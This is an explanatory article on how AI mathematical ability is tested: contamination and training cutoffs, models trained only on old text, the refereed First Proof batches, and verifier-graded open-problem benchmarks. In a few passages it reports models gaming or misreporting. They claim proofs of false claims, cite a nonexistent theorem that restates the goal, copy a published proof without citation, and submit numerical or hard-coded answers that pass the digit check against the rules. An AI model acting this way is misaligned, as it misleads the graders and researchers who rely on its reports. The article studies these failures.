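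The researchers split the papers by date for three older models, and all three did better on the newer ones. The researchers suggest that the models had trained on a lot of mathematics from shortly before their cutoffs, which made current topics more familiar. But Zhang, Dev and colleagues also used the abstracts of the RealMath papers for the fill-in-the-blank tests described in the previous section, and there the same three models did worse on the newer papers, by 3.5 to 5.3 percentage points. The models probably did remember something from the older papers that the rewritten questions didn't reveal.

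Models could also answer some questions without the supporting text. On the computer science papers, o4-mini scored 42.3% with the text and 21.6% without it, and could answer even when a question used symbols without defining them. Zhang, Petrui and colleagues think the model inferred what the symbols meant. It may also have remembered some answers from training, because those papers date from May 2022 to October 2023 and its stated training cutoff is June 2024. Some answers may also be guessable from the form of the question. For example, 1 is a sensible guess when a question asks for the limit of a ratio.

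Several groups have since built on this approach. *EternalMath* (2026) turns theorems from the past two years into problems, each with a program to check the answer. *LemmaBench* (2026) takes lemmas from new papers and asks for proofs, so it isn't limited to theorems with a short answer. However, it relies on a language model to judge the proofs. People only need to measure the judge's reliability, which they can do much less often than they add new lemmas.

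MathArena, the platform described in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), releases new questions monthly. A language model writes questions from recent papers and checks that each is well posed, self-contained and doesn't follow from earlier work. It also checks that the paper's authors have relevant expertise. A person then reviews the questions. Models get no tools on these questions, since a web search could find the source paper. By May 2026 the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 74% on research-level questions.

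### How new is a new paper?

Choosing papers by date keeps a test new to a model only if the developer's stated training cutoff is accurate. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Language Model from 1913* that reported cutoffs can differ from effective ones, even for current models. A cautious evaluator can leave a gap of several months between the stated cutoff and the first paper in the test. The two-year window in *EternalMath* instead raises the risk of including papers from before the cutoff. If a set covers 2024 and 2025 evenly, a model whose training ended in January 2025 could have read about half of it.

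The result may also be older than the paper. An author often proves a special case in an earlier paper, gives talks or circulates a draft before posting the final version. A model that has seen any of these may only need to fill in the last step. *Beyond Benchmarks* includes a check for earlier work, but it will probably miss some cases. Some of the mathematicians who proposed problems for First Proof also missed earlier work.

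New papers are also becoming less independent of the models. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of the mathematics preprints posted in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. Much of the other acknowledged use may be help with writing or searching the literature. Evaluators can leave out theorems that a model helped to prove, as Yao and colleagues do when they score related models, but only if the papers acknowledge the help.

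Finally, frequent replacement makes scores harder to compare. MathArena collected 103 of its short-answer research questions over four months, or about 26 a month. With 26 questions, a score of 74% has a margin of error of roughly 17 percentage points, so even a large change from one month to the next could be due to chance. The platform also doesn't run every model on every set. It estimates the missing results from how other models did on the same questions, which is sensible but assumes that models differ in fairly regular ways.

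A program that generates problems on demand avoids the uncertainty about dates. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) generates puzzles such as Sudoku, with more than 10¹⁵ possible versions of each kind, and uses a solver to compute the valid answers. This prevents a model from memorizing a particular puzzle, but not from learning the methods for solving such puzzles, which are well known.

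### Training a model on old text

General relativity has been tested for a century, but every current model has been trained on text about it. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained only on text up to 1911 could discover the theory as Einstein did in 1915. An evaluator could grade that model's attempt at a major scientific discovery against a well-tested answer.

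Telling a current model to forget what happened later doesn't reliably remove that knowledge, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), especially when the knowledge bears on the question only through cause and effect. For example, a model told to advise an investor in early 1929 might turn cautious without mentioning the crash. Researchers therefore train "vintage" or "history" models from scratch on old documents.

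Several groups built such models in 2025 and 2026. Economic historians trained the Ranke-4B family, with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) applies the idea to classical Chinese. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the largest one they knew of at the time. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and scientific journals.

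Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM on text up to 1913 and compared it with other history models. The table gives their results on ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions, and on a list of historical events. A model counts as recalling an event if it adds some correct information to the description it was given, even if it gets the year wrong.

| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | ARC-Easy | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled |
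|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 30.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.34 billion | 33.9% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 53.3% | 0.9% |

All five models are weak. A modern model with only 4 billion parameters scored 77.4% on the same science questions. On the harder ARC-Challenge, TypewriterLM scored 27.9%, where guessing among four options would give about 25%. Some of the gap with modern models comes from unfamiliar language. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of everyday situations in the style of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while a modern model's score fell from 66.2% to 54.0%.

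Levine and colleagues ran a simpler test of new ability by asking models trained on pre-1931 text to write Python programs. Each model got a few example programs and 100 attempts at every problem. All the correct solutions were either single-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the most interesting one, the model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The researchers took this as a hint that the model understands inverse functions, though it could also have been a lucky one-character edit.

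They propose testing whether a model can rediscover later inventions, and report no success at it. Failure at this stage would be little evidence about whether language models in general can make discoveries, because a model that can't reliably answer grade-school science questions would not have found general relativity whatever its training date.

Larger models should do better, but the supply of old text limits how large they can usefully become. In April 2026 Levine and colleagues estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Text quality is also a constraint, because software has to transcribe scanned pages. In their experiments, models learned only 30% as efficiently from conventional software transcriptions as from human ones, though simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer transcription systems make fewer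 errors but sometimes insert modern facts into old documents.

### How later text leaks in

Keeping out later text has proved difficult even with these small models. One version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as the US president in 1936 and list some of his laws. The 13-billion-parameter version also has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues say two likely sources are modern documents with the wrong date and old books with introductions or footnotes added later.

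Luo and colleagues found that their own model, TypewriterLM, contained information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both leaks to specific volumes in the training data. Library records often date a journal by the year it began, so later volumes of a journal founded before 1913 had passed the date filter.

Later knowledge can also enter through the training that turns a model into an assistant. The talkie team used one Claude model to judge their model's answers and another to hold practice conversations with it, and an earlier version of their model picked up the habit of answering in lists. Luo and colleagues were stricter, requiring almost every word in TypewriterLM's example answers, apart from basic words such as "the", to appear in the pre-1913 passage the answer came from. They still used a Claude model to write some of the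 questions, which people then reviewed for later knowledge.

To look for leaks, they also measured each model's surprise, in bits per byte, at descriptions of events from 1700 to 2025. If a model gives the next byte a probability of one half, its surprise is one bit, and at a probability of one eighth it is three. The history models' surprise rose around their cutoffs, while a modern model's stayed fairly flat. This shows that the cutoffs mostly worked, but an average over many events can easily hide a few leaks.

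The low recall of later events in the table offers limited reassurance about leakage, because these models also recall few earlier events. TypewriterLM recalled 0.6% of later events and 20.3% of earlier ones. If it recalled leaked events as readily as legitimate ones, its training text would cover about 3% of the later events. The true share may be higher, since a fact in one misdated journal is harder to learn than one in hundreds of books. It may also be lower, since some of the 0.6% may be good guesses from the description. Luo and colleagues expect leakage to get worse as models grow, and a rediscovery would only start to be plausible with larger models.

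Even if the answer hadn't leaked into a model's training data, the people questioning the model would know it and could reveal it through their questions. Asking whether gravity might be a curvature of space and time supplies much of the discovery. A fair test would have to present only the puzzles that physicists had in 1911, with enough neutral material around them that the choice of puzzles didn't give the answer away.

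### Does a right answer mean right reasoning?

FrontierMath, RealMath and MathArena's short-answer questions all grade the final answer, which a model can reach without a valid argument. One RealMath theorem gives the number of triangles in a Peisert graph, a kind of network with *q* points, as *q*(*q* − 1)(*q* − 5)/48. If a model could run programs, it could count the triangles in the four smallest such networks, which have 9, 49, 81 and 121 points. Assuming the answer is a cubic formula, it could then find the four coefficients that fit, check the result on the network with 361 points, and get full marks without proving the formula.

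Mathematicians also find formulas from patterns in smaller cases, and recognising the pattern takes skill. But the proof may be most of the work, and a short-answer test doesn't measure it. The difference between finding an answer and proving it matters less when a problem asks for one very large number and has no smaller cases to find a pattern in, because a model would then have to do most of the mathematics to get the number right.

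Zhang, Dev and colleagues read 500 wrong answers to their own questions and found that 51% misused a theorem or formula. In one example, a model swapped the order of two integrals without checking the condition that allows it. The same shortcut would give the right answer whenever the condition happened to hold, so correct answers probably contain some of the same mistakes.

Current models can often write valid proofs when asked for them. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the proofs of the 2026 USA Math Olympiad, which a jury of language models marked and people then reviewed. But in its tests with false research claims, models frequently said they had proved them. On FrontierMath, models are told to explain their reasoning before they submit an answer, but the explanation doesn't affect the score. Experts could estimate how many correct answers rest on a faulty argument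 by reading a random sample of their explanations, which would take much less work than grading every one.

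## Can a test use research problems that are solved but not yet published?

First Proof, a test run by mathematicians, requires complete proofs instead of short answers, and specialists read and grade each one. Its problems have been solved but not published, like Vera's lemma when her proof was still only on her laptop. The organizers ran three rounds in 2026 and made the rules much stricter after the first, because its results were so hard to interpret.

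### An open trial in February

The first ten problems came from the research of eleven mathematicians, with at most one from each. Abouzaid and colleagues explain in their paper on this first batch that they tried about 20 candidates on Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro. They kept a question only if the models could restate it correctly from a one-page description and found no earlier answer that its author had missed.

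The proofs had to be about five pages or less, because the organisers thought the models of the time could not manage much more. Most of the questions were therefore lemmas from longer papers, and many were not important enough to publish separately.

Trying out the questions risked leaking them, because the organisers had to send them to the companies whose models were about to be tested. The organisers switched off the setting that lets a company train on a user's chats, but Google still kept the chats for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. As the organisers read the terms, Google could keep a chat for up to three years if one of its human reviewers had looked at it. The organisers tried to keep their own proofs private, so a leak would mainly have exposed the questions. That is less serious than leaking the proofs, but it would still give a company extra time to work on the questions.

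In early February the organisers published the questions and the encrypted answers, which were to be decrypted on 13 February. Anyone could take part, using any model with full web access. The organisers asked participants for complete transcripts but had no formal grading scheme, only a message board where mathematicians could discuss the attempts.

According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, publicly available models confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two held up under expert review. OpenAI published attempts from an unreleased model on 14 February. It first claimed at least five were probably correct, then raised the number to six, but mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the work as a one-week "side-sprint" and acknowledged that its methodology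 "leaves a lot to be desired".

OpenAI's figure of six is hard to interpret. Its model had worked alongside mathematicians, although First Proof's rules prohibited human mathematical ideas, and the organisers had no way to enforce those rules on tests they didn't run. OpenAI also made the claim of correctness itself, based on feedback from experts it had consulted. Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* reports that the organisers found some other entries nearly impossible to check, and that in some cases they couldn't tell how much of the work the AI had done by itself. Checking a long proof in a narrow field can take a specialist days, and nobody had arranged for specialists to do it.

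### How the organisers ran the second batch

For the second batch, in June, the organisers tested the systems themselves and recruited referees. Abouzaid and colleagues asked mathematicians in many fields for problems that needed a nonstandard insight and had a proof of at most eight pages. The proof must not have appeared on the internet or in any public forum. Contributors also agreed not to work for AI companies between March and September 2026.

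Before the tests, each contributor registered a statement describing what was new in the proof, how it worked and how hard the problem had been. This made it harder to conclude afterwards that a problem was easy just because a model had solved it. The statements also helped with interpreting the results.

Gilbert reports in *First Proof, Second Proof* that there were about 20 candidate problems. In late April their authors tried them on several models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, this time through a service with *zero data retention*, whose provider promises not to keep the queries. None of these models solved any of the ten problems that the organisers eventually chose. Because of the trials, the organisers also dropped the two candidates whose answers were nearly in the literature.

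To guard against leaks, the organisers needed zero data retention, which wasn't available for GPT-5.5 Pro, OpenAI's strongest public model. They therefore couldn't check beforehand whether the problems were easy for it, and it later passed five of the ten. Screening out problems that a standard approach can solve also makes the test harder than a random sample of lemmas, so a 50% score doesn't mean that a model could prove half the lemmas a mathematician needs.

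The organisers accepted four systems, all of which used only publicly available models:

- ProofCouncil, a harness from a team mainly at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, which relied mostly on GPT-5.5 Pro
- the Moonshot Harness from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), which used the same model
- GPT-5.5 Pro itself, with a single prompt for each problem
- Momus, a harness from Princeton that used Gemini 3.1 Pro

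Each system got all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to return proofs of up to 12 pages, with no human help. The organisers ran the code on cloud machines they controlled. The systems could call their models over the internet and fetch some outside material, such as papers. Afterwards the organisers published the proofs, referee reports, logs and harness code.

ProofCouncil returned nothing for Problem 6 because of errors in OpenAI's service, so there were 39 submissions. The organisers recruited 30 referees, three for each problem, from names the problem authors had suggested. The referees met at Harvard for two days in early June. Each submission was labelled with a random animal name, and two or three referees read it and gave it one of four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject.

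The organisers told referees to class a revision as minor rather than major if they trusted any competent specialist to fix the error without further review. Referees were also told to give a correct and comprehensible proof at least the "minor" grade, however poor its writing or citations. The top two grades counted as a pass.

### What the referees decided

| Problem | ProofCouncil | UCLA | GPT-5.5 Pro | Momus |
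|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 2. Discrete geometry | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 3. Discrete probability | Minor | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 4. Metric geometry | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 5. Stochastic equations | Flawless | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 6. Lattice theory | No submission | Flawless | Flawless | Reject |
| 7. Combinatorial topology | Flawless | Minor | Flawless | Minor |
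| 8. Matroids and tropical geometry | Reject | Major | Reject | Reject |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | Major | Reject | Major | Reject |
| **Passes** | **6** | **5** | **5** | **1** |
| **Model cost** | **$3,186** | **$4,799** | **$117** | **$1,014** |

Of the 39 submissions, 17 passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. In their survey of AI and formal mathematics, Jiang and colleagues warn against reading this as a score of 70%, since no single system passed seven problems. ProofCouncil might have passed seven without the technical failure, because it did at least as well as GPT-5.5 Pro on every other problem. This is probably why Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, credits the best model with "six or seven". The Princeton team reported faults that had corrupted parts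 of its run, so Momus's single pass may understate what it can do.

ProofCouncil cost 27 times as much as GPT-5.5 Pro and passed one more problem. About 61% of its spending went on the three problems it failed, while four of its passes cost $215 between them. UCLA's harness cost 41 times as much as the model it was built on and passed the same number of problems. (The figure for Momus is an estimate from list prices.)

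*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the referees' 100 individual recommendations. By that list, the referees agreed on the grade for 30 of the 39 submissions. They disagreed about whether a submission should pass only once, over UCLA's solution to Problem 7, for which two referees wanted minor revisions and one wanted major revisions. The editors passed the solution.

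This agreement overstates how reliable the grading was, though it is impressive for such a difficult task. Seventeen of the unanimous verdicts were rejections, and some of those proofs had obvious faults. The referees could also ask each other mathematical questions during the meeting, so their judgements weren't fully independent. The grades within the passing range look less reliable. On Problem 7, GPT-5.5 Pro and Momus received the same recommendations, one "flawless" and two "minor", yet the editors rated the first solution flawless and the second as needing minor revisions.

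### What did it take to pass?

Problem 2 was a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands, which are strips joined into a loop with a half twist. Richard Schwartz had proved that a smooth paper band must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide, and published the proof in 2025. For First Proof, he replaced the paper with a surface made of triangles that can stretch in certain directions, so that a system couldn't answer by quoting his theorem.

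Before the tests, Schwartz wrote that a system would have to find its own proof or recognise that his paper was relevant and translate its argument. He thought a good graduate student who knew his paper could do this fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. He said he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his own.

Three systems passed under the test's rules because their mathematics was correct, but all three had translated Schwartz's argument. ProofCouncil's solution followed his paper line by line in places, including its diagram labels and terms such as "T-patterns", but never cited it. UCLA's bibliography included older work on the problem but left out Schwartz's paper. GPT-5.5 Pro cited him only as background to the second half of its proof, though the first half followed his closely. Abouzaid and colleagues say they would have flagged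 such a solution for plagiarism if a person had submitted it.

Adapting a proof to a new setting is a useful skill, and ProofCouncil's solution also included a construction from six triangles that surprised the referees. But the main ideas of Schwartz's new proof were already in print, so keeping the proof secret did not make the problem new in the sense that matters most. Abouzaid and colleagues found that the systems generally did best on problems that resembled published results.

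Solving Problem 5 is much better evidence that a system can work out an argument for itself. The problem concerns a curve that changes under constant random noise, with an extra push wherever its height is zero. The question is whether this process can have more than one long-run statistical equilibrium. Three mathematicians had needed four to five weeks to show that it can't, partly because the push is too abrupt for the standard methods.

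ProofCouncil proved the same result differently. It used a recent tool, the stochastic sewing lemma, to show that the push has only a limited effect, and then applied a classical argument. One of its intermediate results was stronger than the corresponding step in the human proof. All three referees rated the solution essentially flawless. The model calls cost $313.

GPT-5.5 Pro failed the same problem because it cited a theorem as true everywhere when it is only true almost everywhere. That gap was the problem's main difficulty, and the referees thought a non-expert would struggle to spot it. The result therefore depended heavily on the harness. It is harder to judge whether ProofCouncil's approach is a new idea, since the tools it used already existed.

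No system made substantial progress on Problem 4, which Larry Guth had solved years earlier as a postdoctoral researcher but never published. The problem concerns how one four-dimensional box can be mapped onto another without increasing any areas. ProofCouncil found some of the ideas in Guth's proof, though not the most original one, and stated that its solution was incomplete. UCLA's system proved a weaker theorem. GPT-5.5 Pro deduced its answer from a theorem that it attributed to one of Guth's published papers, but the paper contains no such theorem, and the supposed theorem was essentially the result the system had been asked to prove.

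The time people had spent on these problems was a poor predictor of how well the systems did on them. Guth estimated that he spent a third of his working time on Problem 4 for two weeks, or three to four working days. Problem 6 took its authors four or five months in total, yet two of the three systems that submitted a solution solved it essentially without error. Problem 7 took its authors only a few hours, and all four systems passed it.

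### How far did the author's proof help the referees?

The referees evidently had the human solutions. One wrote that ProofCouncil's attempt at Problem 4 contained "some of the ideas in the author's solution", and another mentioned an estimate that also appears "in the problem solution". *DeepMind and OpenAI autonomously tackle First Proof*, by aichats, likewise says in its summary of the planned rules that referees would receive the author's proof alongside the AI solutions. At least one referee seems to have known the material even better. In a report on Problem 2, this referee complained that a bibliography omitted the referee's own paper, and the missing paper was Schwartz's.

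A reference solution helps most when a submission reaches the wrong conclusion. Momus tried to prove that the answer to Problem 1 was no. The referees already knew it was yes, so they could reject the attempt without finding the exact step where it failed. A reference solution also helps when the submission takes the same approach. GPT-5.5 Pro's solution to Problem 6 used the same general strategy as the human proof, so the referees could use that proof to help them follow an argument that one of them described as having its "conceptual underpinnings stripped out".

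Having the human proof helps referees much less when a submission takes another route. All three passing solutions to Problem 9 differed from the human one and from each other, so referees had to check each argument separately. For Problem 8, ProofCouncil relied on a supposedly known fact that turned out not to be in the literature. The referees spent a long time on it and decided that it was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. They already had a complete proof of the theorem, but it didn't help them determine whether this other approach could work.

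At least six of the failed submissions cited a paper that did not support a crucial step. To catch this, a referee has to know the literature or look up the citation, and the author's proof may not use that paper. The systems also tended to explain routine steps in detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones, which makes a faulty proof slow to read. Abouzaid and colleagues do not compare referees who had the author's proof with referees who didn't, so it's unclear how much time the author's proof saved.

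Even the author's solution to Problem 3 was incomplete. The problem concerns a weighted average of coin flips, where each coin counts as 1 with probability *p* and as 0 otherwise. The task is to find the values of *p* for which the average is at least *p* with probability at least *p*, whatever the weights. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov had proved that this holds for every *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶. It might hold for every *p* up to 1/3, but they suspected that proving this would be about as hard as settling a conjecture open for almost 40 years.

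ProofCouncil did not find their link to this conjecture or prove their result. It showed that the property holds when *p* is 1/*k* for any whole number *k*, and when *p* is 2/*k* for *k* of at least 6. It also found counterexamples for every *p* between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. All three referees judged the work correct and new, and recommended minor revisions. Their decision was sensible, but they were grading a partial answer to a problem that remains partly open, so this pass means something different from a pass on Problem 6.

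### The third batch

First Proof tested five systems between 2 and 5 October and published the results on 14 October. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) describes a procedure similar to June's, except that human proofs could be up to 12 pages long. About 30 referees now gave separate scores for correctness, exposition (how clearly the proof is written) and attribution of earlier work, so a plagiarised argument could no longer go unnoticed in a single passing grade.

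The correctness score ran from −1 to 1, and an average of at least 0.5 counted as correct. A system that submitted nothing got zero. If a correct proof scores 1, a wrong one scores −1 and the chance of being correct is *q*, the expected score from submitting is *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1, which is above zero only if *q* is above one half. This rewards a system for recognising that its proof is probably wrong and withholding it, which spares the referees from reading it.

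| System | Main models | Web search | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro, GPT-6 Astra and others | On | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | On | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | On | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | Off | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | Off | 0 |

At least one system solved each of the ten problems. Siege, a harness from Anthropic, declined to answer five problems and got three of the other five right, so its score of 3 out of 10 understates how reliable it was when it did answer. Humanize, the only entry built on an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), made major errors in every submission. MerLean solved fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra did alone, so adding a harness does not always help.

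First Proof (2026) reports that the run cost $1,888 for ProofCouncil and $36 for GPT-6 Astra, both well below the June costs for ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model. Attribution also improved, but referees judged the citations adequate in only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions and 7 of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions got a negative average score for exposition.

The announcement says that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June. ProofCouncil's gain is two only if it gets credit for Problem 6 in the second batch, for which it submitted nothing. The comparison is weak in any case because both the problems and the scoring had changed, which is why Jiang and colleagues advise against pooling the two batches. A rise from 5 to 7 could also easily be due to chance. Even if the ten problems were a random sample from a larger set, a score of 7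 out of 10 would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%.

Comparisons within a batch are more reliable because every system faced the same problems. A gap of 9 to 0 is far too large to be luck, but some of it may come from finding useful papers, since ProofCouncil could search the web and Humanize could not.

OpenAI and Anthropic have given First Proof unrestricted donations, and both had systems in the third batch. Blind refereeing makes favouritism harder, and outsiders can check the verdicts because First Proof publishes the submissions and reports.

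### The price of a fresh problem

Each mathematician produces only a few suitable questions a year, but there are thousands of research mathematicians, so a determined organiser could probably find enough problems for many more batches. Graders will probably be harder to find. GPT-5.5 Pro produced its ten solutions for $117, but grading the second batch took 30 specialists two days, or about a day and a half of expert time per submission if everyone attended throughout.

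Each new system submits up to ten proofs. With two or three referees per proof, ten proofs require 20 to 30 more reports. Organisers can reduce this work by letting systems decline problems, as in the third batch, but referees still have to read every submitted proof.

First Proof also uses up its problems by publishing them with their solutions. The organisers could keep the problems secret, as the people behind ProofCouncil do with IMProofBench, their own collection of research problems. But six of the ten problems in the second batch came from papers that were already in preparation, so their solutions were unlikely to stay secret for long.

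Researchers can still run a new system on the old problems, but the grading is usually less reliable. In September 2026 Jiang, Zhang and colleagues tried their harness, Ansatz, on the second batch with web access off and reported that it passed all ten problems. Nine solutions were complete, according to a model that checked the proofs, and the tenth was a partial answer to Problem 3. Ansatz solved Problem 4 only after the researchers lifted its time limit and made it reconsider its approach. They then ran it on the third batch and had a second model compare its conclusions with the published answers, which they acknowledge was not a review of the proofs. Several wrong submissions in June had reached the right conclusion with proofs that contained a gap or a false citation, and comparing conclusions would have missed those errors.

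The limit on proof length has risen from five pages to eight and then twelve as the systems improved, but it still excludes most major theorems. Longer proofs take longer to referee, so the test would need some limit even if the models could handle any length. The test also starts from a question that a mathematician has already stated precisely. Abouzaid and colleagues think finding good questions and definitions is at least as important as proving the results, but they have no concrete proposal for testing AI on this skill.

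## Can a computer program check the solution to an open problem?

First Proof needs referees because its answers are proofs. Some open problems instead require a mathematical object, such as a polynomial or a network, and a program can quickly check whether a proposed object has the required properties. A problem has a *generator-verifier gap* if its solution is hard to find but easy to check. Two benchmarks, HorizonMath and FrontierMath: Open Problems, use this gap to grade research problems without referees. Epoch AI keeps FrontierMath: Open Problems separate from its FrontierMath problems with known answers.

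One of Epoch AI's open problems was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, the smallest size still unsettled when *Formal Conjectures* used Hadamard matrices as an example. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. For example, the rows + + + +, + − + −, + + − − and + − − + form a Hadamard matrix of order 4, because each pair agrees in two positions.

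To check a proposed matrix, a program compares every pair of rows. There are 222,778 pairs with 668 positions each, so the program makes about 149 million comparisons, which takes an ordinary computer a few seconds. But there are 2^446,224 ways to fill the grid, a number with 134,327 digits, so no computer could try them all.

In August 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a solution on X, a Hadamard matrix written as plus and minus signs. Nechita (2026), in *New Hadamard matrices*, describes checking it on a phone with about 20 lines of Python. The post didn't explain how Alpöge, two other people and Claude had found the matrix. The check doesn't require an explanation, which makes it easier, but a correct answer without one may teach mathematicians very little.

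### Formulas, records and constructions

*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version of HorizonMath, which has 103 unsolved problems and 10 solved ones. Most of the 113 problems require an exact formula for a number that people can already calculate approximately. For example, a 2024 paper on spinors, which are objects used in physics, contains an integral equal to about 1.77425. The model has to find a *closed form* for it, meaning a finite expression built from permitted constants and functions, with no integrals or infinite series left to work out.

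The verifier evaluates the model's expression and accepts it if it agrees with a reference value to 20 decimal digits, or to all the digits the researchers have verified if there are fewer than 20. For the spinor integral, GPT-5.4 Pro proposed Γ(1/4)²/(8√π) + Γ(3/4)²/√π, where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. This expression agrees with the reference value to 140 digits.

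Other problems require the model to beat a published record. In one, it has to fill seven rows with six whole numbers each, with every row starting at 0 and increasing. Every difference between two numbers in the same row must be unique across the whole table. The best published table has 112 as its largest number, so the model needs one whose largest number is at most 111. A program can check exactly whether a table meets these conditions.

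To solve each of the remaining unsolved problems, someone must find an object that nobody has found yet. An example is a set of three 10-by-10 grids of digits in which each digit appears once in every row and column. Overlaying any two grids must produce each of the 100 possible pairs of digits exactly once. Mathematicians don't know whether three such grids exist.

A model could pass the digit comparison on the closed-form problems by submitting a program that calculates the integral numerically. A language model therefore inspects each answer first and rejects any that use forbidden operations, such as numerical integration or a hard-coded decimal. The table shows the effect of this check. Each model had one attempt at each problem, apart from a few extra runs of GPT-5.4 Pro on problems it had already solved.

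| Model | Solved problems answered (of 10) | Unsolved problems answered (of 103) | Passed the numerical check but broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 7 | 6 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 6 | 4 | 50 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 | 3 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| GLM 5.1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, scored 10 out of 113. It would have scored 60 without the judge, a language model that rejected the other 50 answers, so the score depends heavily on how the judge interprets the rules. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may miss subtle loopholes or reject unusual but legitimate answers. If five of the 50 rejections were wrong, correcting them would raise the score to 15.

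The 10 solved problems are included to check whether a model can handle the format at all, and even the best model failed three of them. A model that can't find formulas people already know will probably not find new ones, so the zeros in the table are unsurprising. But ten problems is a very small sample, and some of the successes may come from memory because the solutions are published.

Experts checked the answers to all six open problems that GPT-5.6 Sol Max solved, three of which GPT-5.4 Pro had also solved. Four of the answers are closed forms, and two improve published bounds. No model produced any of the missing objects, such as the three grids. The researchers had rated three of the six problems as probably within reach of known techniques and three as needing significant new insight, but they describe these ratings as a rough guide.

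It's also unclear how hard people had tried to solve these problems. AI agents compiled the first list from the literature, and experts then narrowed it down. The paper on spinors didn't give a closed form for its integral, so the problem counts as unsolved, but perhaps only because nobody had spent much time on it. Collecting problems this way takes little effort, but solving one of them is weaker evidence of research ability than solving a problem that specialists have tried and failed to solve.

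### Choosing problems that people have failed to solve

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) aims to provide a "denominator" for AI's successes in mathematics, which are otherwise hard to put in proportion because people mostly hear about the problems AI solved.

Working mathematicians propose the problems, often from their own research. A call for proposals on the website of 3Blue1Brown, the maths video channel, offers them a paid contract to write an explanation of the problem, an exact prompt for the AI and a verifier with test cases. Contributors also estimate how many people have seriously tried to solve the problem and how long the best-placed mathematician would need. For the first 14 problems, a pilot set that Epoch AI released in early 2026, those estimates ranged from one to four weeks up to three to ten years. In *FrontierMath*, its announcement of the pilot, Epoch AI warns that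 contributors thought their time estimates might be no better than noise.

An editorial board of three mathematicians, Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik, reviews the proposals. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* sets out four levels of significance:

- *Moderately interesting*: someone posed the problem at least ten years ago and at least two independent teams have worked on it.
- *Solid result*: a strong researcher in the area would be happy if a typical paper of theirs solved a problem like this.
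- *Major advance*: people across a broad area, such as number theory, would want to understand at least the outline of the solution.
- *Breakthrough*: the typical mathematician in any area would want to know about it.

Rating the problems in advance makes it harder for anyone to decide, after a model succeeds, that the problem was trivial.

For some problems, such as the Hadamard matrix, the verifier checks a single object. Others ask for a construction that works for every whole number, and no program can check every number one by one. For these problems, the model submits an algorithm, and the verifier runs it on numbers that have no known construction and are too large for a simple search. Epoch AI tests the verifiers on variants of the problems whose solutions are already known.

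Anyone can read the problems, but Epoch AI charges for access to the verifiers to help pay the mathematicians. When the set grew to 50 problems in July 2026, OpenAI was the only buyer. If the verifier accepts a solution, the buyer has to tell Epoch AI and the problem's contributor, and they share the right to publish the solution. Selling access is reasonable, but a company that can check its own answers can also make thousands of private attempts. If it did, a success it announced would be weak evidence of how often its model succeeds.

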